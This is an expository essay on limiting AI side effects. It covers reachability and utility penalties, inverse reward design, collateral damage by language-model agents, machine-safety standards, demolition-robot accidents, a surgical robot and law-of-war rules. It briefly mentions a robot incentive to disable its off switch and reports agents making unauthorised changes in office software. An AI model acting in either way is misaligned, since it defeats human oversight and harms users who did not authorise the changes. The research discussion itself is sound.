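Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by what it makes impossible. Call a complete description of the robot and its surroundings a state. R(x; y) is 0 if the robot can never get from state x to state y, and closer to 1 the fewer steps it needs. The penalty compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, such as the one that would exist if the robot had done nothing:

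d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)}

The sum runs over every possible state y, and |S| is the number of states, so the result is the average loss of reachability. At each step the robot receives r − β × d, where r is the task reward and β sets the size of the penalty.

This method penalizes damage even when the task requires it, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the size of the reward to make the robot do the task anyway. A robot that smashes a vase to take a shortcut gains only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the gain. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette would lose the whole reward by refusing, so it breaks them. This is the range between 2 and 8 again, and the method works only if the task is worth much more than the care it takes.

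An earlier penalty depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so the robot is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. The researchers compared the two penalties in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box into a corner is quickest but leaves it stuck. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer and leaves it movable, though the robot ends up on the far side and can't restore the original arrangement. The robot with the earlier penalty pushed the box into the corner, and the robot with relative reachability pushed it sideways. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best score on a measure that included safety. The experiment therefore shows that a good β exists, but not how to find one without already knowing which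 effects are bad.

Averaging over states also means that the more a job destroys, the less the penalty protects everything else. Suppose everything in a building is either intact or permanently broken. Removing one wall makes the half of all states in which it stands unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5β. Breaking the pipe as well removes half of the remaining states and raises the penalty to 0.75β. If the job is to remove ten walls, the walls alone make 99.9% of states unreachable, and breaking the pipe adds only 1/2,048 of all states. For sparing the pipe to be worth 2 points of effort, β would have to exceed 4,096, and the robot would then lose more than 4,000 points for doing its job.

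The average also gives every state equal weight. In the same simple model, killing a tenant and breaking a vase each remove half of all states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure damage by how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals. A factory robot that wrecks a machine can no longer make anything that needs the machine, so the damage affects many goals at once. The goals can even be random. The method, attainable utility preservation, uses this reward:

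R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the robot could still get on another goal, i, if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The division keeps the penalty on a similar scale across situations, and λ sets its strength.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, which would let it keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. Counting gains is a nuisance for a demolition robot because removing a wall lets it into the next room, so the penalty covers the access it gains as well as the wall it destroys.

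In tests on five small grid worlds, the method achieved the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and a robot with no penalty in two. Turner and colleagues attributed the advantage over relative reachability to the method's choice of baseline and to its counting gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices. They also found that reaching the goal earned only 1 − λ, because it ended the game and put every other goal out of reach, so the robot never finished when λ was above 1.

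*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a harder test in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. A program earned points for some changes to the cells, and its side effects were measured by how much it disturbed green patterns unrelated to the task. The method needed only one additional goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. On a task that rewarded building grey cells while yellow ones spread at random, the method earned 111% as much reward as a program without the penalty and caused 39% as many side effects.

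Another task, the closest to demolition, rewarded removing red cells. The method matched the ordinary program's reward on this task but prevented only about a quarter of its side effects. A cruder penalty, applied to any cell that differed from its starting state, prevented far more damage but reduced the reward. One task isn't enough to show that destruction weakened the method, but the result gives little reason to expect the method to work well on a building site. In a separate test on another of the building tasks, raising λ far enough made the program stop moving.

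Researchers are still studying how to set λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to other ways of scoring an action, adjusts λ while the system runs, and gives guarantees on how often bad outcomes occur over the long run. These guarantees suit frequent, minor damage such as scratched floors, but they are less reassuring about gas explosions, because a low average can still include one.

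### Future tasks

In later work, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method therefore pays the robot for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

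F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is higher the faster the robot could complete task i from state s. D is 1 when the current task is over and a smaller constant before that.

On its own, a reward for keeping future tasks possible gives the robot a reason to interfere. If a person is about to eat some food, the robot would be rewarded for taking it away, because eating it would make every future task involving that food impossible. To prevent this, the researchers compare the robot with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The robot gets credit for a future task only if both robots could complete it. Since the person would have eaten the food if the robot had done nothing, the robot gains nothing by saving it.

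The researchers tested the method on tasks that require irreversible change. In two of the grid worlds, the robot collects coins, which vanish when it picks them up, and boxes block its way. Pushing the boxes against the walls is faster but leaves them stuck. The table gives the average number of side effects per game.

| Extra reward | Vase in the way | One box | Two coins, two boxes | Three coins, three boxes |
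|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to calculate |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Picking up a coin makes it impossible to return to the starting state, so further damage could not reduce the second kind of reward. The robot with that reward therefore did as much damage as a robot with no extra reward. The future-tasks robot went around the boxes, because some future tasks might involve moving them. This is good evidence that a penalty can protect other things during a job that does permanent damage, although the worlds are tiny and the estimated version still made mistakes.

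The researchers chose the highest β that still let the robot complete its job. In the wall example, that means raising β until just before the robot stops working. This method doesn't require knowing which side effects are bad, but it requires trial runs, which a demolition contractor would want to do in simulation.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability when every action has a predictable result. If all future states are equally likely goals, breaking a gas pipe will therefore add little to the penalty for removing ten condemned walls here too. The designer can avoid this by excluding from F every future task that requires one of the walls to be standing, since nobody will need the walls again. Tasks that require gas stay in F because the tenants will need it tomorrow. Removing the walls then incurs no penalty, and breaking the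 pipe rules out half of the remaining tasks, however many walls are on the work order.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that expect particular kinds of later work. In one example, a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task puts it in the blue region, where the next task needs a different block to go. The anticipatory planner uses slightly more effort to put it where it won't interfere.

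The baseline requires the same information about what the job is for. The 2018 paper recommends comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the robot is penalized only once for each change. Otherwise, a robot that had taken down a removable partition might collect its reward and then put the partition back to avoid further penalties. The 2020 paper recommends comparing with doing nothing from the start. In its example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. If the robot was already penalized for the vase when it opened the door, it has no reason to close the door behind it. A robot should close the door but leave the partition down, and no baseline distinguishes these cases unless the objective identifies the change the job is meant to make.

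### Letting one large effect through

An exemption can cover a result instead of an object. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were concerned with AIs powerful enough to reshape the world while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. They write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR

where u is the task, R is the AI's total impact on the world and μ is the weight on impact. To measure R, they compare the world with one in which the signal to switch the AI on never arrived. One version checks billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of one of Jupiter's moons. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and "do nothing else", and consider a formal definition of low impact elusive.

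Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to get useful work from such an AI by starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something, because the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the wall example, if working around the pipe loses 6 points, a robot whose penalty is slowly falling stays idle until b drops below 5, and then it adopts the careless plan.

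One proposal for limiting an AI's other effects is to specify the wanted effect. The simplest version leaves the AI's output, such as a message, out of the impact calculation. This stops the AI from influencing the world in other ways but does nothing to make the message itself safe. A better version exempts a successful result. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce that its choice outperformed all the others. The impact measure then compares two worlds in which that announcement was made, one with the AI and one in which a random pick succeeded. The AI may make success more likely, but a world in which it succeeds should otherwise look like one in which people were lucky.

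We would compare the demolition robot's effects with what would happen if the robot stayed off and the wall came down anyway, probably because the contractor sent a human crew. This comparison exempts everything that normally follows from removing a wall, including the larger room and the builders who arrive the next day. A burst pipe still counts as damage if a crew would rarely burst one. Exempting more than the wall itself is usually what the client wants for a building.

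The measure is too lenient in the fuel depot case. If the depot had burned down without an attack, the fire would probably have reached the people sheltering nearby, so their deaths would look like a normal part of the result and the measure would count almost none of them as the weapon's impact. Exempting only the depot itself and penalizing harm to each person separately avoids this.

Armstrong and Levinstein also imagine using two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and has an objective that counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. When both AIs are on, the laser hits the asteroid. This method fails for robots that can observe each other working, as most robots in a demolition crew could.

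### Asking what the robot may change

A robot could also ask. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of a robot's surroundings into three groups: free ones that it may change, locked ones that it may not, and unknown ones. Until someone answers, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It looks for the plan that earns the most reward among plans satisfying

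x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

where x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. In other words, the plan must have no chance of changing anything without permission.

To avoid tedious questions, the robot asks about a feature only if its best plan would change that feature under some set of answers. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The robot doesn't ask about a third box and another door because no best plan changes them. If it may ask about only a few features, it picks the set of questions with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best alternative set. In 1,500 simulated trials, this method found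 questions as good as those found by an exhaustive search, in much less time.

This approach suits demolition because the wall starts out free and everything else starts out locked or unknown. No penalty applies to the demolition itself, and the robot can ask about an old cable without anyone having to assign a penalty to damaging it. In the wall example, permission to break the pipe would save the robot 2 points, so asking for it is worth at most 2 points.

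The absolute ban on unapproved changes works in the researchers' examples, where actions are predictable. On a real site it would bring back paralysis, so a contractor would have to replace it with a harm budget. Permission to change a feature is also too coarse for a wall, because it doesn't specify whether the robot takes the wall apart brick by brick or pushes it over onto the pavement. The researchers mention conditional permissions, such as letting the robot leave doors open only if it shuts them by the end, but these greatly increase the number of plans to consider. The robot also can't ask about a pipe that is missing from its model of the building.

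In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. This is useful when a job can't begin without permission. Asking doesn't help with a missile that can't wait for an answer, and the people in the shelter would have no say anyway.

People can give permission in other ways. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) combines learning from users' feedback with changes to the surroundings that make side effects less likely. On the demolition site, the contractor could turn off the gas. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person correct a robot by pushing it or moving something in the scene, and treats both as evidence of what the person prefers. A contractor should be able to move a box out of a robot's path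 without writing a rule about boxes, but correcting a demolition machine by pushing its arm aside would be unsafe.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

When a designer writes "10 points for removing the wall" and doesn't mention pipes, a literal-minded robot concludes that pipes are worth nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot reason about why the designer wrote that objective. They assume that designers test their objectives in a particular setting and tend to choose ones that work well there:

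P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(k × V)

V measures how well the robot would meet the true objective in the test setting if it followed the written one. The number k is higher for more skilful designers. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true objectives could explain the written one.

If the test buildings had no gas pipes, an objective that gives pipes no weight and one that heavily penalises breaking them would have led to the same behaviour, so the robot can't determine which one the designer meant. It plans for the worst case among the plausible objectives and stays away from gas pipes.

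In a simulated test of inverse reward design, a robot had to cross a landscape to reach a target. The designer had written the objective with dirt paths and grass in mind but had forgotten lava, which covered 5% of the new map. A robot that took the written objective literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The second robot mostly avoided lava even when it had only raw measurements of the terrain and no category for lava, but it did worse when the written objective relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

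Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's caution also keeps it away from good surprises, such as a pot of gold. This matters more when the job is to break something. If every test wall was brick and the condemned wall is concrete, the robot has no evidence that the designer wanted it to destroy concrete, so it plans for the worst plausible objective and leaves the wall alone. The remedy is to identify the target explicitly and apply the caution to everything else.

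A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from testing. Suppose the designer tested it in a derelict building and didn't care when it smashed dead pipes. The robot would treat this as evidence that breaking pipes is acceptable, and unless it could tell dead pipes from live ones, it would apply the same lesson in an occupied building.

A related method, which Turner and colleagues credit to Rohin Shah and colleagues, infers what people want from the state of the world. If a room contains intact vases, people must have taken care not to break them, so the robot should too. On a demolition site, the same reasoning would lead the robot to protect the condemned wall, because people have also been careful not to knock it down until now.

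*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a more recent theoretical study of objectives that designers get wrong, notes that limiting an AI's capabilities reduces both the danger and what the AI can achieve. It suggests letting the AI keep learning people's preferences while it works. In the wall example, the robot would update its view of the pipe when the contractor objects, ideally before the first blow.

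### Side effects in language-model agents

Much of the newest evidence comes from AI agents that use office software, where researchers can record every change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 ordinary requests involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each request, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, plus a few for routine bookkeeping, and counted every other change as collateral damage. This is the simplest form of exemption for changes that a task permits.

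The models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Typical mistakes included forwarding one of two emails with the same subject without asking which the user meant, and commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. The 12.8% figure includes ambiguous requests, where the only correct response was to ask. On clear requests, the models did something unauthorised in 4.1% of successful runs. The rate of collateral damage across all runs ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models from the same makers may do better.

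Telling three of the models to confirm before acting reduced collateral damage by 52–71%, but they completed 13–17 percentage points fewer tasks. That trade-off is easier to justify for a robot that can do permanent damage than for an assistant that can make up for a mistake with an apology.

The researchers measured whether a change was authorised, not whether it did harm. They would therefore count a harmless extra comment as unauthorised, but not a disastrous change that the user had permitted. The line between authorised and unauthorised changes was sometimes debatable. Three people reviewed a sample of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, but were divided on others. The majority agreed with the researchers' list on 72 of the 78. A demolition contractor would have the same difficulty deciding whether a work order to remove a wall also covers cracks in the plaster beside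 it.

One alternative to a list is to have another AI model review the work and flag bad side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested this on agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 identified 75.8% and 12.1%. The models may have flagged some of the missed side effects as another kind of mistake, since the test required the right label. But a reviewer that can't distinguish a side effect from a failure at the task is a poor substitute for a work order that names the wall.

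## Intended use in demolition, surgery and machine-safety standards

Manufacturers were selling machines that cut and crush long before researchers studied side-effect penalties. The manufacturer decides what the machine is for, works out how it could injure people in that use, and reduces the danger before anyone switches it on. Manufacturers mostly don't program the machine to weigh damage against benefit.

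### How ISO 12100 defines harm

The general standard for this work is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The edition in force dates from 2010. The first draft of its replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), went to a vote that ended in March 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage*, the second draft failed its vote and the working group agreed to try again. BSI, the British standards body, published the third draft, *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), on 20 July.

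The 2024 draft defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", so a robot that knocks down a wall does no harm in this sense and needs no exception. The draft also leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, though it notes that the same method works for them. If a robot demolished the wrong wall without hurting anyone, the mistake would therefore be a matter for the contract rather than the standard. The standard would apply if the robot ruptured a gas pipe, because escaping gas can injure people.

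*Intended use* means using the machine as its maker describes. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use the designer didn't intend but which results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as reaching past a barrier to pick up a dropped tool. The designer has to plan for both, so a warning in the manual doesn't end their responsibility for predictable mistakes.

Husqvarna's *DXR140 Operator's manual* defines the demolition robot's intended use as demolishing, cutting and detaching parts of buildings, including in places where a collapse may bury it. The machine is not for towing, lifting, or use in areas classified as explosive. The manual also excludes environments that are dangerous to the operator or people nearby, which, read literally, would rule out most demolition. The permitted uses and exclusions are compatible only if the operator and everyone else stay outside the area the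 machine can endanger, so the intended use also covers where people stand.

ISO ranks the ways of reducing a risk:

1. **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard or makes it less dangerous by changing the machine itself.
2. **Safeguarding** adds guards or protective devices for hazards that remain, such as a sensor that stops the machine when someone approaches.
3. **Information for use** warns people about whatever risk is left.

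ISO's earlier edition, from 2003, gave the reason for this order. A safer design usually stays safe, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

This is a ranking of methods, and it doesn't put safety above the task as the absolute rule that paralysed the robot did. The designer may stop once the risk reduction is *adequate*, which means that it at least satisfies the law and takes account of the current state of the art. This works like a harm budget set by lawmakers and the industry. International standards often refer to "tolerable risk", but CEN-CENELEC reports that EU machinery law doesn't recognise the term and refers to "residual risk", the risk that remains after the designer has done everything required. This dispute over terms has helped to delay the new edition.

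### A risk assessment for the wall

A designer who follows the standard first sets the machine's limits: what people will use it for, how much space it needs, and how long its parts will last. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, decides whether the risk needs reducing, and repeats the process after each change.

For the robot in the partly occupied building, part of the result might look like this:

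| Hazard | Change to the design or method | Safeguard | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer hits a person | Operate the robot from a distance | Barriers, and a sensor that stops the arm | Keep out while the machine is on |
| Wall falls on a tenant | Take the wall down in small pieces from the top | Seal off the rooms on both sides | Show the operator which walls bear loads |
| Robot tips over | Wide outriggers (extending legs) | Block the arm until the outriggers are down | Don't work on steep slopes |
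| Gas escapes | Shut off and empty the pipe | Limit how far the hammer can reach | Mark the pipe on the drawings |

The designer can't remove the hazard of the hammer's force. A smaller hammer might be enough for a thin wall, but one too weak to hurt anyone would also be too weak to break brick. Most of the risk reduction therefore comes from the measures in the other columns, nearly all of which keep people away from the hammer.

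The safe distance between people and the machine depends on how fast the machine stops. Suppose the arm reaches 4 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to stop after a sensor detects someone. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a person could cover 2.4 metres in that time. The sensor therefore has to detect them at least 6.4 metres from the machine, plus a margin for error.

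Stopping a demolition robot's arm doesn't stop a brick that is already falling. A brick drops 3 metres in about 0.8 seconds, and a tenant on the far side of the wall may have no warning, so that room has to be empty before the first blow. In its operator's manual, the Swedish manufacturer Brokk (2018) distinguishes a machine's *operating zone*, which ends where its arm can reach, from its *risk zone*, which can be considerably larger and changes with the height of the wall, the slope of the floor and the way one collapse can set off another. The operator has to keep redrawing the risk zone during the job.

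Shutting off the gas is still the safest measure for the gas pipe, so it would be a mistake to leave the gas on and spend months training the robot to avoid pipes.

### Demolition robots in 2026

The idea for the first Brokk machine came from a smelter in northern Sweden. According to Brokk (2026), the brothers Lars and Per-Martin Holmgren saw people doing dangerous demolition work by hand inside a furnace and imagined a remotely operated machine that could do it instead. Brokk says over 8,000 of its robots are in use.

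Demolition robots are robots only in a loose sense. Brokk describes its product as a remote-controlled machine with one operator. A Husqvarna DXR140 has a three-part arm on caterpillar tracks, and the operator moves it with two joysticks, over Bluetooth or a cable. If a joystick is already out of its neutral position when the operator switches on the remote control, the machine blocks the corresponding movement. KHL's *Brokk introduces Pedestal Boom based on demolition robot technology* describes a fixed rock-breaking arm that an operator can control by video from 2,000 metres away.

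None of these machines decides what to break. Autonomy is more advanced in digging. In June 2026, MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* (2026) reported that an autonomous Develon excavator had worked on a live construction site for the first time. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) demonstrated three runs in which an excavator took five scoops in a row without human intervention while the pile changed shape. This was a small demonstration, and earth scooped from the wrong place can usually be put back. For demolition tools, *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) addresses the more basic problem of controlling the hammer. The robot in the running example plans its own blows, which the machines Brokk and Husqvarna sell do not yet do.

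### Two crushed operators

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries described the best-documented accidents with these machines in *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots*, a 2019 alert based on preliminary data.

In the first case, an operator wearing the remote control at his waist was cutting up a heating and ventilation system with a shear attachment. After repositioning the machine, he went to move its power cable without putting the machine into emergency stop, and bumped the control against it. The machine moved, an outrigger pinned him against a wall, and he lost consciousness. A co-worker tried the remote control, but the machine wouldn't move. Others cut the power, pushed the machine with a small loader, and freed him after several attempts. His chest was severely crushed and he missed several months of work. He was an experienced operator who usually worked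 with a partner, but he was alone that day.

In the second case, an operator was chipping concrete while standing in a narrow gap between the machine and the side of an excavation. When he pressed the hammer harder against the concrete, the front outrigger lifted. The machine lurched forward and the outrigger came down on his foot, breaking bones and damaging nerves. He had 23 years' experience in construction but only five days on this machine. His employer had assessed the job and identified the swinging arm as a hazard, but had missed the outriggers.

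Outriggers, which stabilize the machine, hurt both men. The shear and the hammer, which do the intended damage, didn't strike either of them, so a rule limiting the robot to breaking what was on the work order would not have prevented either accident.

Both men were also somewhere they weren't supposed to be, for ordinary reasons. If a machine has a trailing cable, someone will need to move it, so this looks like foreseeable misuse that designers have to plan for. Yet most of the department's recommendations are about training, planning and following the manufacturer's instructions, the kind of protection that ISO ranks last. The main technical suggestion is a proximity warning system, such as one using radio tags. A control that works only while the operator squeezes a second switch might have prevented the first accident, unless the bump also squeezed that switch.

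A machine that stops automatically can still injure someone when it restarts. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a 2015 death at a water-bottling company where driverless forklifts stopped for obstacles and restarted once the way was clear. A piece of plastic had apparently caught on one forklift's forks. Investigators believe that a worker reached under the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him, and pulled it free. The forklift restarted and the forks came down on him. A demolition robot that stops for tenants should therefore stay stopped until someone has checked the room, even if it no longer detects anyone.

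### What the injury figures leave out

Nobody counts demolition robot accidents separately, so we can't compare how dangerous these robots are with how dangerous other robots are. Schoonover and colleagues explain that US injury records have no standard code for robots, so researchers have to search the accident descriptions for likely words.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths through a keyword search. In 32 of them a robot moving under its own power struck or caught the worker, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. Most involved fixed industrial robots. The search terms included "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", so a report about a "remote-controlled demolition machine" would not have matched.

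Nonfatal injuries are far more common. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. Claims fell by about half over the period. Three-quarters of them involved robot arms in workspaces shared with people, but the number of people who worked beside such arms is unknown, so it is unclear whether sharing the space was more dangerous. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) looked only at severe injuries and found 77 accidents across the United States from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mainly amputated fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The crushed foot in Washington fits the pattern for mobile robots.

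The useful comparison would be with demolition by hand, which is very dangerous. OSHwiki, a European reference site on workplace safety, cites a German finding that the risk of a fatal accident is 15 times higher in demolition than in the rest of construction. A machine that lets the operator stand well back probably saves more people than it injures, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

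### Robots that may touch people

When a robot hands parts to a worker, the two can't be kept apart, so engineers allow contact and limit how hard it can be. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out these limits in 2016, and ISO added its content to ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025.

The specification gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for different parts of the body. When a robot squeezes a hand against something, the force limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is twice as high for a brief knock when the hand is free to move away. The specification makes no such allowance for blows to the face or skull. Its pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 volunteers until it began to hurt.

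Borut Povše and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana had tried a more direct method in about 2010. They programmed a small assembly-line robot to move to a point where a volunteer's forearm already was. Six men, all colleagues of Povše, each took 18 blows at different energies, some from a blunt tool and some from a sharper one. They rated each blow on a scale from painless to unbearable, and rated most as mildly or moderately painful.

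The experiment seems to break Asimov's First Law to make robots safer, although the volunteers had consented. It could show how pain depends on a tool's shape and energy, but tests on six men's forearms are a poor basis for limits that must also protect an older worker's hand. The Mainz study was much larger, and it stopped at the onset of pain, which left a wider margin before injury.

These limits replace "never touch anyone" with a number that an engineer can measure, which is a real advantage over the general rules in earlier sections. They also show why the same solution can't work for demolition. Husqvarna gives the DXR140's standard hydraulic pressure as 200 bar. At that pressure, a piston 5 centimetres across pushes with about 39,000 newtons, some 280 times the limit for a hand. No setting would both break the wall and be safe to touch. (A demolition robot could still use the limits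 while it was only carrying tools.)

### A robot that cuts tissue

A surgical robot can't be kept away from the patient or limited to gentle contact, and an incision is harm under ISO 12100's definition. Medical devices have their own risk standard, ISO 14971, which lets a manufacturer accept a risk that it can't reduce further if the medical benefit outweighs it. Whether the surgeon may operate on a particular patient then depends on that patient's consent.

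SRT-H, a surgical robot that Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, chooses its own movements, whereas most surgical robots copy a surgeon's hand movements. It performs the stage of gallbladder removal that involves closing off and cutting two tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood. In 17 steps, the robot takes hold of the gallbladder, puts three clips on each tube, and cuts each tube between the clips, withdrawing its instrument after each action.

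Two neural networks control the robot. One processes the camera images and outputs an instruction in plain language, either the next step or a correction such as moving an arm to the left. The other turns the instruction into movements. The researchers trained them on about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, then tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 steps on all eight, correcting its own mistakes, though it worked more slowly than a surgeon.

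Eight successes in eight operations is impressive for a robot working on soft tissue that varies from one animal to the next, but it is weak evidence of safety. A robot that fails in about 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing.

The task limits what the robot may cut in two ways. First, it begins after the two tubes have been exposed, so a person has already done much of the work of deciding what to cut. This matters because one of the most serious mistakes in real gallbladder surgery is cutting the main bile duct after mistaking it for the smaller one. Second, the robot cuts only after the clips are on, so the clips mark where to cut.

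This resembles the work order in the demolition example, except that the robot learned the sequence by imitation, and its training gave it no separate rule against cutting anything else. Good behaviour in a test doesn't show that a constraint is in force, as with the Pac-Man player that avoided ghosts without a rule against eating them. A safer system would add a check outside the networks that locks the scissors unless they are between two clips. This check wouldn't show whether the clips are on the right tube, but a surgeon could confirm this before the first cut.

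### Intended purpose in EU law

EU product law gives the maker's stated purpose legal force. The 2024 AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose helps determine whether the system is "high-risk", and so which duties the provider has. Those duties include assessing the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that makes someone else's system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties.

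Including advertising in the definition is sensible because it stops a company from selling a robot as able to demolish any structure while its manual permits only small ones.

Under the Act as adopted, most high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

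The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, describes a matching timetable for the supporting standards. The regulation keeps ISO 12100's order of risk reduction and also protects property where appropriate. An outside body must assess some safety systems that learn, such as a camera system that stops a robot's arm when it recognises a person. Makers must also consider hazards they can foresee arising as a machine's behaviour develops after sale.

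Neither law helps with the fuel depot. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### When the uses are too many to list

Everything so far depends on someone knowing in advance what the machine will do, which is already hard with demolition robots. Brokk tells customers that its machines work in so many environments, and on so many kinds of job, that it is difficult to advise them of every possible risk. Instead, it gives examples and makes supervisors and operators responsible for assessing each site. They must locate load-bearing walls, cables and pipes, and stop if something becomes dangerous.

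This arrangement can work because a person is present to make the missing assessment, but even then it is not reliable, as the employer who overlooked the outriggers found. If the robot plans its own work, the manufacturer can't leave the gaps to an operator's judgement, and has to either narrow the intended use or give the robot some way to recognise a job it shouldn't start. Narrowing the intended use is easier to check. For example, the manufacturer could sell a robot that removes only unreinforced interior walls, in empty rooms, with the gas off.

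The standard's categories also assume that people cause surprises. Foreseeable misuse covers an operator who steps over a barrier, but it doesn't obviously cover a robot that adds the pipe to its own work order, because nobody misused the robot or intended what it did. The 2024 draft of ISO 12100 begins to address this by adding the evolving behaviour of AI to the things designers must consider when they identify hazards. But such behaviour is much harder to predict than someone moving a cable.

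A maker can hardly list the uses of a machine with no particular job. The maker of a household robot that can pick up any tool can't assess every object in every home. The AI Act addresses a similar problem in software with separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A maker can still limit such a robot's speed and strength, which reduces the danger whatever the robot is doing, but those limits would also prevent it from demolishing a wall. The robot would need extra force for heavy jobs, and somebody would have to decide when to allow it.

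## Rules for lethal force written as a program

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, states the conditions under which soldiers may kill, so it is already a detailed set of rules for people whose job involves harm. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology turned part of this law into a program, the *ethical governor*, which checks each attack that a robot's software proposes before the robot can carry it out.

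### The four principles

Most of the relevant rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers group the rules under four principles, which the table applies to the fuel depot with civilians sheltering nearby.

| Principle | Article | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | 52(2) comes closest | The attack must offer a definite military advantage | Burning a depot that the enemy has abandoned gains nothing |
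| Distinction | 48 | Attack only military objectives, never civilians | The force may aim at the depot but not at the shelter |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Fifty deaths in the shelter would be excessive if the fire only delayed a few trucks |
| Precautions | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm | Use a smaller warhead if it would still destroy the fuel |

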